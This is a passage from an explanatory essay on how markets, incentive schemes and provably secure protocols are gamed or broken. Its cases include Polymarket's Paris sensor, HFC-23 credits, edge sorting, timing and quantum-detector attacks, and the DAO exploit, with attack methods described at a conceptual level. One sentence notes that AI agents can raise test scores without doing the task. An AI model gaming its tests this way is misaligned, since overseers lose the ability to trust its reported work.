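He still needs people willing to sell him 10,000 contracts at a cent each. If traders think there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will move the reading, they will want at least 5 cents a contract, and $100 will buy no more than 2,000. Suspicion makes tampering less profitable, but the price then partly reflects the chance of tampering rather than the weather.

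### The Paris temperature sensor

Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, takes bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026, it settled them with readings from one sensor owned by the national weather service, Météo-France, at Charles de Gaulle airport.

The temperature at the sensor spiked on two days in April, and each spike set that day's maximum. On the evening of 6 April, it jumped from 17.8°C to 21.1°C, according to the Météo-France data in Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*. On 15 April, it reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, and then climbed to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

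Traders bet about $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day's volume was more than double that of a typical April day. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) puts the biggest win on 6 April at $14,000, but Euronews (2026) reports that a user made almost €30,000 by betting on more than 21°C when most people expected 18°C.

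The second win is better documented. A user called xX25Xx bet $119 that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those figures imply a price of just over half a cent per contract, so other traders regarded the question as almost settled. The user later deleted the account.

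Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it had relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor's data. Two meteorologists, Ruben Hallali and Paul Marquis, thought somebody had probably held a heat source near the sensor. Users of online forums suggested a battery-powered hairdryer, which nobody has confirmed. Getting close would not have been hard, because the station stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence and with no camera watching it, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026).

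The winnings alone are weak evidence of tampering. So many people hold long-shot contracts that somebody will profit whenever a sensor malfunctions. The analytics firm Bubblemaps reported that the winning stake was 20 times the user's typical bet and that no other station in the area recorded the second spike. Both findings are harder to attribute to luck. The physical findings may matter most, but Météo-France has not published them.

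On 19 April, Polymarket began settling its Paris bets with a sensor at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. It did not announce the change or reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. Ta Nea gives the maximum penalty for the suspected offence as seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

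In July, the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website because it was promoting unlicensed gambling. In its statement, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (ANJ, 2026), the regulator also mentioned the weather bets, writing that sensors "may have been hacked". Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique ou le cours du* (2026) reported in August that Polymarket had challenged the block in court. The block was still in force on 30 October (Guyot, *Polymarket piraté*, 2026). The tampering remains a suspicion, which no court is known to have confirmed.

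Even if the sensor only malfunctioned, traders who had correctly judged the weather lost money, because the contract paid according to the reading. False readings could also endanger flights, since pilots and air traffic controllers use the same data for take-offs and landings, and a gambler deciding whether to heat a sensor has no financial reason to consider that risk. Hallali noticed the spikes because his firm monitors the station for insurance contracts that pay out automatically when the weather meets a stated condition.

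In the 1920s, American betting pools used the official temperatures printed in newspapers, and gamblers offered government weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Would more sensors have helped?

Le Bourget's sensor is again a single source. The obvious repair is to use several, but the result depends on how the market combines them. Suppose Polymarket had used three stations on 15 April, and the other two had recorded maximums of 18.8°C. The average would have been

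$$\frac{21.9+18.8+18.8}{3}\approx 19.8$$

so one false reading would still have moved the result by a degree. The median, or middle value, would have stayed at 18.8°C. To move the median of three sensors far, somebody has to tamper with two.

That raises the cost of an attack, but perhaps not enough. If heating one sensor costs $500 in time and risk, heating two costs $1,000, still well below the $9,900 in the example. At $500 per sensor, an attack would become unprofitable only if the attacker had to heat 20 sensors, which means taking the median of 39. The number of sensors has to grow as people bet more money on the same question.

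The sources also have to be independent. Three websites that republish the same Météo-France reading are a single source. Reporters can also be pressured, and The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes. If the market instead relies on a crowd to vote on what happened, a briber may be able to win the vote for free, as in Buterin's example.

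Some contracts can't use distant sources. An insurer covering an airport needs the temperature at that airport. It could compare the reading with nearby stations and delay payment when they disagree, but somebody would then have to decide whether the reading was false or the weather was unusual. A smart contract that takes its prices from a small market has a similar problem, because a trader can move the prices there.

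### Waste gas made to be destroyed

Extra sensors don't help when the measurement is accurate but participants have changed what it measures. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet part of their emission limits by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere.

Some of the projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from the manufacture of a refrigerant called HCFC-22. HFC-23 warms the climate so strongly that one tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €10 per credit, a plant could earn €117,000 by burning a tonne of the gas. In *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007), Michael Wara estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. He also estimated that manufacturers could earn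 almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 20 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. If it runs the process less cleanly and makes 30 tonnes of HFC-23, it earns another €1.17 million at the same credit price for destroying the extra ten tonnes. Its meters accurately record that it produced and destroyed 30 tonnes. But the credits are supposed to represent a reduction compared with what would have happened without the scheme. No meter can measure that, and without the scheme the plant would not have produced the extra ten tonnes.

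The scheme's administrators foresaw some of this, so they excluded new plants and capped the amount of waste that could earn credits. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined Russian plants in a related Kyoto scheme. Every project that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another potent greenhouse gas, produced unprecedented levels of waste once it could earn credits for the increase. The timing makes an innocent explanation, such as ageing equipment, unlikely.

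If a plant destroys all its extra waste, the gas itself does not harm the climate, but the credits do, because their buyers emit more carbon dioxide on the basis of a reduction that never took place. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. By Wara's figures, governments could have paid for the destruction directly at about a fiftieth of the price, and the plants would have had little reason to make more waste.

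### Power bids designed to collect compensation

Electricity grid operators choose which power stations to run by comparing their owners' offers. A station costs money to start and can't run below a minimum output, so the market price may not cover its costs when the operator switches it on. To keep owners willing to take part, operators promise to make up the difference.

As a simplified example, suppose the market price is $30 per megawatt-hour and a station's cost is $40. The station should normally stay off, but if the operator needs it to run, the owner receives an extra $10 and breaks even. California let owners register certain costs at up to twice the true level, to allow for changes in fuel prices. An owner who registers $80 receives the $30 price plus $50 in compensation, for a profit of $40, so he wants the operator to switch on a station whose power isn't worth producing.

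JPMorgan's energy-trading company controlled power stations that were usually too expensive to compete. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), its traders used twelve bidding strategies in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012 to obtain payments of this kind. Some offers were negative, which made a station look so cheap that the operator's software scheduled it. In July 2013 the company agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits. It admitted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

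The operators' software accepted the bids, so at least under the auction's format they were legal strategies in Hurwicz's sense. FERC used a general rule against market manipulation to catch JPMorgan, but only after the bank had collected the money. The compensation scheme was sound if owners took their costs and the operator's orders as given, but they could influence both.

### Heart patients and priority

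Doctors who treat patients waiting for a transplant have a better motive than gamblers or traders. In October 2018, the American transplant system adopted new rules for allocating hearts to adults. The rules set six levels of priority and were meant to favor the patients most likely to die. Because degrees of illness are hard to compare, the levels depend partly on the treatment a patient receives. A patient with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that doctors insert into the main artery to help a failing heart, could qualify for the second-highest level.

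Before the change, fewer than a tenth of heart recipients were on a balloon pump while they waited. Soon afterwards, about a quarter were. Patients had not become that much sicker, so the rules must have influenced what doctors did.

The treatment may still have been right. Under the new rules, a patient with a balloon pump might get a heart within weeks, so a temporary device made more sense than surgery to implant a long-term pump, which carries its own risks and makes the later transplant harder. A doctor who cared only about the patient in front of her might choose the balloon pump for good medical reasons that the rule had created. But if she chose it for a patient who would have done as well on drugs, that patient took on the risks of the device and moved ahead of somebody who may have been sicker. The overall increase doesn't show how many cases were of each kind.

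An earlier change in the rules for livers is a better test. Until 2002, being in intensive care helped move a patient up the American liver list. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), Jason Snyder found that the use of intensive care before transplants fell sharply after this rule ended, particularly where several transplant centres competed for the same organs. If doctors had used intensive care only according to medical need, the rule change and the number of competing centres should not have affected its use so much.

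The liver system replaced its intensive-care criterion with a score based mainly on blood tests, which are harder to manipulate than a doctor's choice of ward. The heart system kept its treatment-based levels but tightened their requirements. In 2023 its board decided that a balloon pump should generally count towards the second level only if drugs had already failed. The new condition is closer to the fact the designers care about, though it still relies on the doctor's judgement that the drugs have failed.

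### Rewarding forecasts without rewarding sabotage

Someone running a prediction market can also try to remove the motive to interfere. Companies have used internal markets to ask employees whether a product will be ready on time. Those employees know a lot about the answer because they are making the product, but they can also delay it. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2007) models this problem and works out how much manipulation to expect in equilibrium and how it affects prices.

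A simple calculation shows why the size of the bets matters. Suppose an employee holds $n$ contracts that each pay $1 if the product is late. She can raise the chance of a delay by $m$, but the effort and the risk to her job cost her $50{,}000\,m^2$ dollars. She chooses $m$ to maximise

$$nm-50{,}000\,m^2$$

which gives $m=n/100{,}000$. With 1,000 contracts, she raises the chance of a delay by 1 percentage point, and with 10,000 by 10 points. A limit on holdings therefore limits sabotage. But it also limits what an honest employee can earn by correcting a wrong price, which was the reason for having a market.

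Another approach is to give forecasters a stake in the result the company wants. *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), by Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo, works out which proper scoring rules never reward a forecaster for making things worse for the sponsor. The simplest way to build such a rule is to add a bonus to an ordinary one.

Suppose an employee thinks the product has a 30 per cent chance of being on time, and the company pays her by Brier's rule. She expects 79 for an honest forecast. If she makes sure the product is late and forecasts that, she gets 100. Now suppose the company adds a bonus of 100 if the product is on time, whatever she forecast. Honesty is still best, because her report doesn't affect the bonus. If $q$ is the chance of finishing on time, her expected payment becomes

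$$100\big[1-q(1-q)\big]+100q=100(1+q^2)$$

This rises with $q$, so she never wants to lower $q$. She expects 109 if she leaves the product alone and 100 if she sabotages it.

The bonus gets expensive when many people could do damage. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which each participant replaces the previous forecast and receives the difference between the two scores. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor owes only the difference between the last score and the first. If the first forecast is 50 per cent, which scores 75 whatever happens, the sponsor never pays more than 25 in total. But if ten employees could each delay the product and each needs a bonus of 100, the company owes 1,000 in bonuses when the product is on time. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the payment needed to rule out sabotage, compared with a mechanism that allows it, unavoidably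 grows in proportion to the number of participants.

The worst case may be too pessimistic for a company. Its employees already have salaries and careers that depend on finishing products, which give them some of the same incentive as the bonus at no extra cost. An anonymous trader on Polymarket has no such stake, and the platform doesn't prefer any particular temperature that it could reward traders for.

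The theorem also assumes the sponsor can observe whether the good outcome happened. If employees can declare an unfinished product ready, the bonus gives them a reason to do so, much as AI agents can learn to raise their test scores without doing the task.

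## How were provably secure games and protocols broken through their equipment and operators?

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random one third of the time cannot lose on average. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If the opponent throws rock, she wins with paper, loses with scissors and ties with rock, so her expected score is

$$\tfrac13(1)+\tfrac13(-1)+\tfrac13(0)=0$$

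The sum is also zero against paper and against scissors, and so against any mixture of the three. The opponent therefore gains nothing by knowing her strategy in advance.

A robot hand at the University of Tokyo beats a human player at rock-paper-scissors however she chooses her moves. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes how a camera reads the shape of her hand every two milliseconds. Software scans a line just behind the fingertips and counts how often the image switches between black and white, which shows how many fingers she has extended. A player takes about 60 milliseconds to form her move. The robot starts about 30 milliseconds after she does and needs less than 30 more to form the winning reply, so the two finish at almost the same time and she can't see the delay.

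The calculation above assumes that the opponent's move doesn't depend on hers, and the rules are meant to ensure this by making both players throw at once. The robot's move depends entirely on hers, so her expected score is −1 however well she randomises. A robot that read her hand in one round in ten and guessed in the others would still gain an average of one point every ten rounds.

Katsuki and colleagues claim a 100 per cent winning rate for their rock-paper-scissors robot, though they report timings rather than a tally of games. A player cannot tell from a single round that the robot is cheating, just as bidders cannot tell when an auctioneer invents bids. The cheating becomes evident over many rounds, because an honest opponent would win 20 in a row only about once in 3.5 billion attempts. If both sides had to commit to their moves in writing, as bidders do in a sealed auction, the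 robot's speed would give it no advantage.

### Edge sorting at a London casino

Punto Banco is a form of baccarat in which gamblers bet on which of two hands, called the player and the banker, will score higher. The odds favour the house by 1.24 per cent on a bet on the player and 1.06 per cent on the banker, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Ivey (Appellant) v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords (Respondent)* (2017). On a £1,000 bet, the casino keeps an average of £12.40 or £10.60 respectively. These figures assume that nobody can tell anything about a card from its back.

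Manufacturers sometimes cut cards so that the pattern on the back differs slightly between one long edge and the other. Players can't use this difference while the cards lie in random directions. In August 2012, professional gambler Phil Ivey and his associate, Ms Sun, got the croupier at Crockfords to sort the cards by direction. Ms Sun pretended to be superstitious and asked the croupier to turn "good" cards one way and "not good" cards the other. Ivey asked to keep using the same cards if he won. The shuffling machine didn't rotate them, so after the reshuffle he could see whether the next card was high before he bet.

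Perfect play with this information gives the gambler an advantage of about 6.5 per cent, or £65 on a bet of £1,000. Ivey won £7.7 million in two days. Nine days later, Crockfords told him it would not pay, and he sued.

Ivey admitted to edge sorting but denied that it was cheating. He had not touched the cards, and the croupier had agreed to every request. The court unanimously ruled against him because Punto Banco is a game of pure chance and he had deliberately fixed the deck. He had done so by tricking the croupier into thinking that the direction of the cards didn't matter, which the judges compared to secretly rearranging the cards himself.

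They also declined to define cheating, leaving a jury to decide what counts in the game in question. So even the boundary between legal and illegal strategies, which Hurwicz takes as given, may be unsettled until someone tests it. Crockfords could wait for a ruling because it still had the money, but a ruling can't make a leaked secret secret again.

### What a cryptographic proof promises

Cryptographers usually define security as a contest against an adversary with a stated list of powers. For digital signatures, the adversary knows the public key, which anybody can use to check a signature, and she may obtain genuine signatures on any messages she chooses. She wins if she can then forge a signature on a new message. The theorem covers every adversary $A$ whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length $n$, and it limits her chance of success:

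$$\Pr[A\text{ wins}]\le\varepsilon(n)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is negligible, which means that as $n$ grows it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

Such chances can be very small. For example, an adversary who makes a trillion guesses a second for a billion years has about a one in 11 billion chance of finding a secret key of 128 random bits.

Most of these proofs are reductions. They show how to turn any successful adversary into a method of solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, such as factoring a huge number. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the adversary wants, as long as the problem is hard, she has only the powers on the list, and the honest parties' equipment does what the model describes.

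### Kocher's timing attack

In 1996, Paul Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that an attacker could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them.

To decrypt a message $y$ in the RSA system, a computer raises it to a secret power $d$ and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number. A common method works through the binary digits of $d$. For each digit after the first, the computer squares its running result, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies by $y$, so 1s take longer than 0s. If $d$ is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the computer goes from $y$ to $y^2$ and $y^3$ for the second digit, to $y^6$ for the third, and to $y^{12}$ and $y^{13}$ for the fourth.

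The adversary sees only the total time, but she can use statistics to find the digits one by one. The time each multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved, and she can calculate it for any message she has seen. Suppose the total comes from 100 steps whose times vary independently, each with a variance of 1. She guesses the next digit, predicts how long that step took for each message, and subtracts her predictions from the measured totals. If she is right, the variance falls from 100 to 99. If she is wrong, her predictions are unrelated to the measured times, and the variance rises to 101. With enough messages she can tell the difference and move on to the next digit.

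The attack violates the assumption that the adversary sees only the messages going in and the answers coming out. It doesn't solve the factoring problem, so it doesn't refute any theorem that assumes factoring is hard. Kocher suggested multiplying each message by a secret random factor before the calculation and removing the factor afterwards, so the adversary no longer knows which numbers the computer is handling.

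Programmers were slow to apply this. In *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical* (2003), David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a private key from a web server across a local network, although many had assumed the delays in a busy server would hide such small timing differences. OpenSSL, the software library they attacked, then began using random factors by default.

### Blinding the detectors in quantum key distribution

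Quantum key distribution lets two people create a shared secret key by sending single particles of light. Its security proofs don't assume that any mathematical problem is hard to solve, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power should be unable to learn the key.

In the best-known protocol, Alice encodes each bit in a photon using one of two settings, chosen at random. Bob measures the photon using one of the same two settings, also chosen at random. He reads her bit if the settings match and gets a random result otherwise. Afterwards they announce their settings, but not their results, and keep the bits for which the settings matched.

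An eavesdropper, Eve, who intercepts a photon must guess the setting. She guesses wrong half the time, and the photon she sends on then gives Bob a random bit, which is wrong half the time, so she causes errors in a quarter of the bits Alice and Bob keep. If they compare 100 of those bits, the chance that Eve caused no errors among them is $(3/4)^{100}$, or about one in three trillion.

The argument requires Bob's detectors to respond to single photons. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues took control of the detectors in two commercial systems, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ Technologies' QPN 5505 (*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, 2010). Continuous bright light stopped the detectors from responding to single photons and made them behave like ordinary light meters, so they clicked only when a pulse exceeded a certain power.

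Eve can then measure Alice's photon and send Bob a bright pulse carrying her result. If Bob uses the same setting as Eve, the whole pulse reaches one detector, and he records her bit. If he uses the other setting, half the pulse reaches each detector and neither clicks. In the Clavis2, a pulse of 932 microwatts always set off either detector, while a pulse of 647 microwatts or less never did. Half of 932 is 466, so the split pulse set off neither detector.

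When Eve would have caused an error, Bob therefore detects nothing. He discards those cases anyway, because optical fibre loses most photons even when nobody is listening. Eve ends up with the same bits as Bob and can calculate the same key by following the public discussion.

Lydersen and colleagues demonstrated control of the detectors but only proposed the full eavesdropping device for these two systems. Others had already built one for an experimental link 290 metres long. ID Quantique added countermeasures, and MagiQ had discontinued its model. Zhiliang Yuan, James Dynes and Andrew Shields of Toshiba replied that correctly operated detectors would resist the attack, and they blamed a resistor in the detectors' power supply. But removing that resistor didn't protect the Clavis2, because stronger light still blinded the detectors by heating them.

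### Can a proof do without trusted devices?

In 2012, *Measurement-Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution*, by Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi, proposed a protocol whose proof assumes less about the equipment, instead of patching each weakness as it was found. Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them, which can belong to Eve. The station measures the photons jointly and announces whether the two bits are equal or different, without learning either bit. If Alice sent 0 and hears "different", she knows Bob sent 1. If Eve measures the photons separately or lies about the result, she causes errors that Alice and Bob can detect by comparing a sample of their bits.

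This removes every assumption about the detectors and is practical over long distances. In 2023, a Chinese team used twin-field key distribution, a related protocol, over 1,002 kilometres of fibre, although the key accumulated extremely slowly. However, Alice's and Bob's light sources must still behave as modelled. In *Laser-Seeding Attack in Quantum Key Distribution* (2019), Anqi Huang and colleagues shone light into a source to make it emit brighter pulses than its owner intended, which undermines the proof.

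Device-independent protocols go further and treat the sources and detectors as sealed boxes that Eve might have built. Alice and Bob test them with a game. Each box receives a random bit, $x$ or $y$, and returns a bit, $a$ or $b$, without communicating with the other. The boxes win if $a$ and $b$ differ when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, or if they match in any of the other three cases. Boxes that follow answers prepared in advance can satisfy at most three of the four cases, so they win no more than 75 per cent of the time on average. Boxes that share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent, because the particles' measurement results are linked in a way that prepared answers can't reproduce. If Alice's and Bob's boxes win clearly more than 75 per cent, Eve can't have supplied all the answers, and Alice and Bob can calculate from the win rate how much secret key they can extract.

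Device-independent protocols are hard to test experimentally because they must count every round, including those in which a detector stays silent. Otherwise, an eavesdropper could hide her failures among the losses. In *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem* (2022), David Nadlinger and colleagues at Oxford avoided this problem by starting a round only after a signal confirmed that two trapped ions were entangled. They produced about 96,000 secret bits in about eight hours, but the ions were only about two metres apart. In the same year, a group in Munich entangled atoms in buildings 400 metres apart and measured correlations strong enough for a key, but collected pairs too slowly to produce one.

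Jian-Wei Pan's group at the University of Science and Technology of China extended the range in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (2026). The 100-kilometre result assumes an ideal run of unlimited length. Over 11 kilometres of fibre, the group created 1.2 million entangled pairs in 624 hours and estimated that each would yield 0.112 secret bits, or about 134,000 bits in total. That is an average of one bit every 17 seconds.

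Even here, security depends on some conditions. Alice and Bob need random numbers that Eve can't predict, and their boxes must not secretly send results out of the room. They also need a way to confirm that they are talking to each other, usually a short key that they already share. Jonathan Barrett, Roger Colbeck and Adrian Kent showed in *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (2013) that a box built by Eve could store Monday's key and reveal it through its behaviour on Tuesday, which Alice and Bob partly discuss in public. Discarding the boxes after each use would prevent this, but it would be expensive.

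The US National Security Agency doesn't support using quantum key distribution for national-security systems until its limitations are overcome. Its reasons include that the technique needs special equipment, that the link is easy to interrupt, and that the security of a real system depends on its engineering as well as the laws of physics. The agency prefers conventional cryptography based on problems it expects to resist quantum computers. That is a reasonable choice for most users, but it brings back the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

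### An election with one key too few

A secure system can also keep a secret from the people who are meant to learn it. In October and November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a leading society of academic cryptographers, held an online election for three directors and four officers. It used Helios, an open-source voting system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and revealing the result required all three parts.

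One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part of the key. The other two had submitted theirs, but the association could not recover the tally without his (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). It cancelled the result, scheduled a new vote from 21 November to 20 December, and replaced Yung, who had resigned as a trustee.

The encryption prevented any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or determine the outcome, which is why the association had required all three parts. But the election could produce a result only if every trustee kept a file safe for a month. heise online's *WTF* observes that a group of professional cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

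For the new vote, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. The standard method for this, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, encodes the secret as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Each trustee receives one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret.

The new rule gives up the protection against collusion that the old one offered, as a reader pointed out under Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Another reader suggested requiring three trustees out of five. To compare the options, suppose each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing the key and, separately, a 2 per cent chance of being willing to collude, and that the trustees' failures are independent:

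| Trustees needed | Chance that nobody can count the votes | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Requiring three of five trustees still prevents any two from colluding, and it allows two to lose their keys. It also requires finding two more trustees. The figures would be too optimistic if the five were close colleagues or stored their keys in the same way.

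### A proof about a hash function that cannot exist

Blockchains are slow, so many of them pass heavy calculations to outside computers and require proof that the answers are right. One way to check a long calculation is to make the prover commit to every step and then ask about a few steps chosen at random. But the prover would have to exchange messages with each user who wants to check the result, and a blockchain has thousands of them.

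In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way for a prover to complete a proof without exchanging messages with a verifier. The prover puts the commitment through a hash function, which bidders can also use to commit to a bid, and the output determines the questions. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the prover answered the right questions.

The security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random number for each new input and the same number whenever that input is repeated. A cheat then can't know the questions before committing to the steps. If a false calculation has a one-in-two chance of passing each of 128 questions, each attempt to cheat is as likely to succeed as a guess at a 128-bit key. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the method secure in this model in 1996.

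A real hash function is a short public program, and other programs can contain a copy of it. *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, uses this fact to attack a type of proof system that the company Polyhedra sells as Expander. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the researchers wrote a program that takes its own hash as an input, calculates the checker's questions in advance, and arranges its internal steps to pass inspection. The checker then accepts a false claim about the program's output.

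They also showed how to hide this program inside another one. Suppose a blockchain uses a program to check whether accounts balance. An attacker can write a version that gives the correct verdict on every set of accounts but contains the hidden code. He can then run it on accounts that don't balance and produce a valid-looking proof that they do.

The 1996 theorem is still correct because it assumes a random oracle, which nobody can copy into a program. Kocher's victims could repair their implementations, but a better hash function doesn't stop the 2025 attack, because any real one has code that the attacker can copy. Researchers had known since the early 2000s that some protocols were secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail, whereas the 2025 attack worked on a system built for practical use.

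Polyhedra quickly adopted a change that the researchers had proposed, and Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev devised another a month later. According to Quanta Magazine, both changes require the program being checked to be simpler than the hash function, so the program can't contain a copy of the function. Some applications may not be able to work within that limit. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to other systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of two well-known designs, Spartan and Aurora. The paper also proved that deriving the first question from the generated statement instead of from the program removes this additional weakness.

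Whether anyone could steal money this way depends largely on who writes the program. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz thinks users are unlikely to choose a program with the hidden code because ordinary ones would be more efficient. He worries more about bugs. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, says the circumstances are still highly contrived. Ran Canetti, who has studied the limits of the random-oracle model for decades, replies that programmers routinely modify code and that auditors could miss the addition. Yogev believes thieves could easily use the attack. Thaler's argument holds for a system that runs one carefully checked program, but it is much weaker for a service that accepts programs from strangers.

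### Are such proofs worth having?

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes questioned the value of security proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007). They argued that the word "proof" gives users too much confidence in a conditional argument, and preferred to call it a "reductionist argument".

Published proofs can be wrong. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption. Their proof of its security led many people to trust it and put it into standards. In 2001, Victor Shoup showed that the proof did not establish the strong form of security people thought it did. Other researchers soon supplied a valid proof for the RSA system, so users had not been in danger, but they had relied on a flawed proof for seven years.

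A correct proof can also promise very little at the key lengths people use. Suppose that factoring a certain number takes $2^{80}$ steps, and that a reduction turns any attack on an encryption system into a factoring method that takes $2^{60}$ times as long as the attack. It follows only that the attack takes at least

$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{60}}=2^{20}$$

steps, or about a million, which an ordinary computer completes in a fraction of a second. The system may be far more secure than that, but the theorem doesn't show it. Designers could use much longer keys to obtain a meaningful guarantee, but then the system would be slower, so they often use the shorter ones and cite the theorem anyway.

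Ivan Damgård, a cryptographer at Aarhus University, defended the proofs in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007). He agreed that they apply to a model and depend on assumptions, and that people often misunderstand them. But he thought theorists and practitioners should respond by paying more attention to what a result means. Without proofs, designers have to build a system, wait for somebody to break it, and then repair it, and they can never be sure they have considered enough attacks. A reduction rules out every attack within the model if a single well-studied problem is hard.

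On the random oracle, however, Koblitz and Menezes were the more trusting side. They kept their confidence in the method because they found the early examples of protocols that failed with every real hash function so artificial. The 2025 attack makes that position harder to defend. Its origin also supports Damgård's complaint about poor communication. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, asked Rothblum to review a planned reward for breaking such proof systems, and he was startled to find that its cryptographers didn't know the older examples.

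The proofs were most useful when they stated the condition that later failed. Proofs for quantum key distribution described how the detectors should behave, so Lo, Curty and Qi could identify that assumption and design a protocol that did not depend on it. The powers attributed to the adversary did not include measuring timing until Kocher's measurements led researchers to add it.

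## Does it help to let software enforce the rules?

Hurwicz's difficulty was that participants can take actions the rules forbid. A smart contract seems to remove this difficulty, because a program that holds and pays out the money can limit participants to the actions in its code. If the program runs a second-price auction, no auctioneer can charge the winner a made-up price. In Hurwicz's terms, the true strategy set would contain only legal strategies, so a theorem about legal strategies would hold for the mechanism as implemented.

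Smart contracts run on blockchains, which are records of transactions that thousands of computers copy and check. At intervals, one computer adds a batch of transactions, called a block, and the others run the same programs to confirm the results. The block producer is whoever decides which transactions go into a block and in what order. On Ethereum, where most of the events below took place, miners produced the blocks until 2022, and validators have produced them since. Validators deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, and lose some of it if they break certain rules.

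### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people contributed ether worth about $150 million, which they planned to invest by voting on proposals. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it. On 17 June, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, through a function that let members leave with their share.

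In simplified form, the function looked up a member's balance, sent the money, and then set the balance to zero. On Ethereum, sending money to another program also runs that program. Suppose the fund holds 100 and the attacker's program has a balance of 10. The fund sends 10, and before it sets the balance to zero, the attacker's program calls the function again. The recorded balance is still 10, so the fund sends another 10. After ten withdrawals the fund is empty. Setting the balance to zero before sending the money would have prevented this.

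In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the attack had only used a feature of the contract. The withdrawals were legal strategies if the code defines the rules. But if the rules are what the members understood them to be, the code failed to implement them. The designers had reasoned about one outcome function, $g$, and the contract computed another, $h$.

The code held the stolen ether in a new fund for several weeks before the attacker could move it. Ethereum's developers used that time to propose a change to the blockchain's own software that would transfer the ether to a contract where members could claim refunds. In an informal online vote weighted by ether held, about 87 per cent favoured the change, though holders of only about a twentieth of all ether took part. The vote was not binding, and the change took effect on 20 July because most miners and exchanges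 chose to run the new software. A minority kept running the old software, and their version of the blockchain, in which the attacker still has the ether, survives as Ethereum Classic.

The members got their money back, and probably few of them regretted it. But a contract still has an operator if a majority can reverse its results, and its guarantee depends on which results that majority will accept.

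### Profit from the order of transactions

A contract with no errors can still give a bad result if somebody controls the order in which instructions reach it. *The Great MEV Heist* (DSHR, 2024) explains that without a central authority to choose transactions, each block producer has to choose its own. Pending transactions therefore wait in a public pool called the mempool, where anyone can read them, and producers pick those offering the highest fees.

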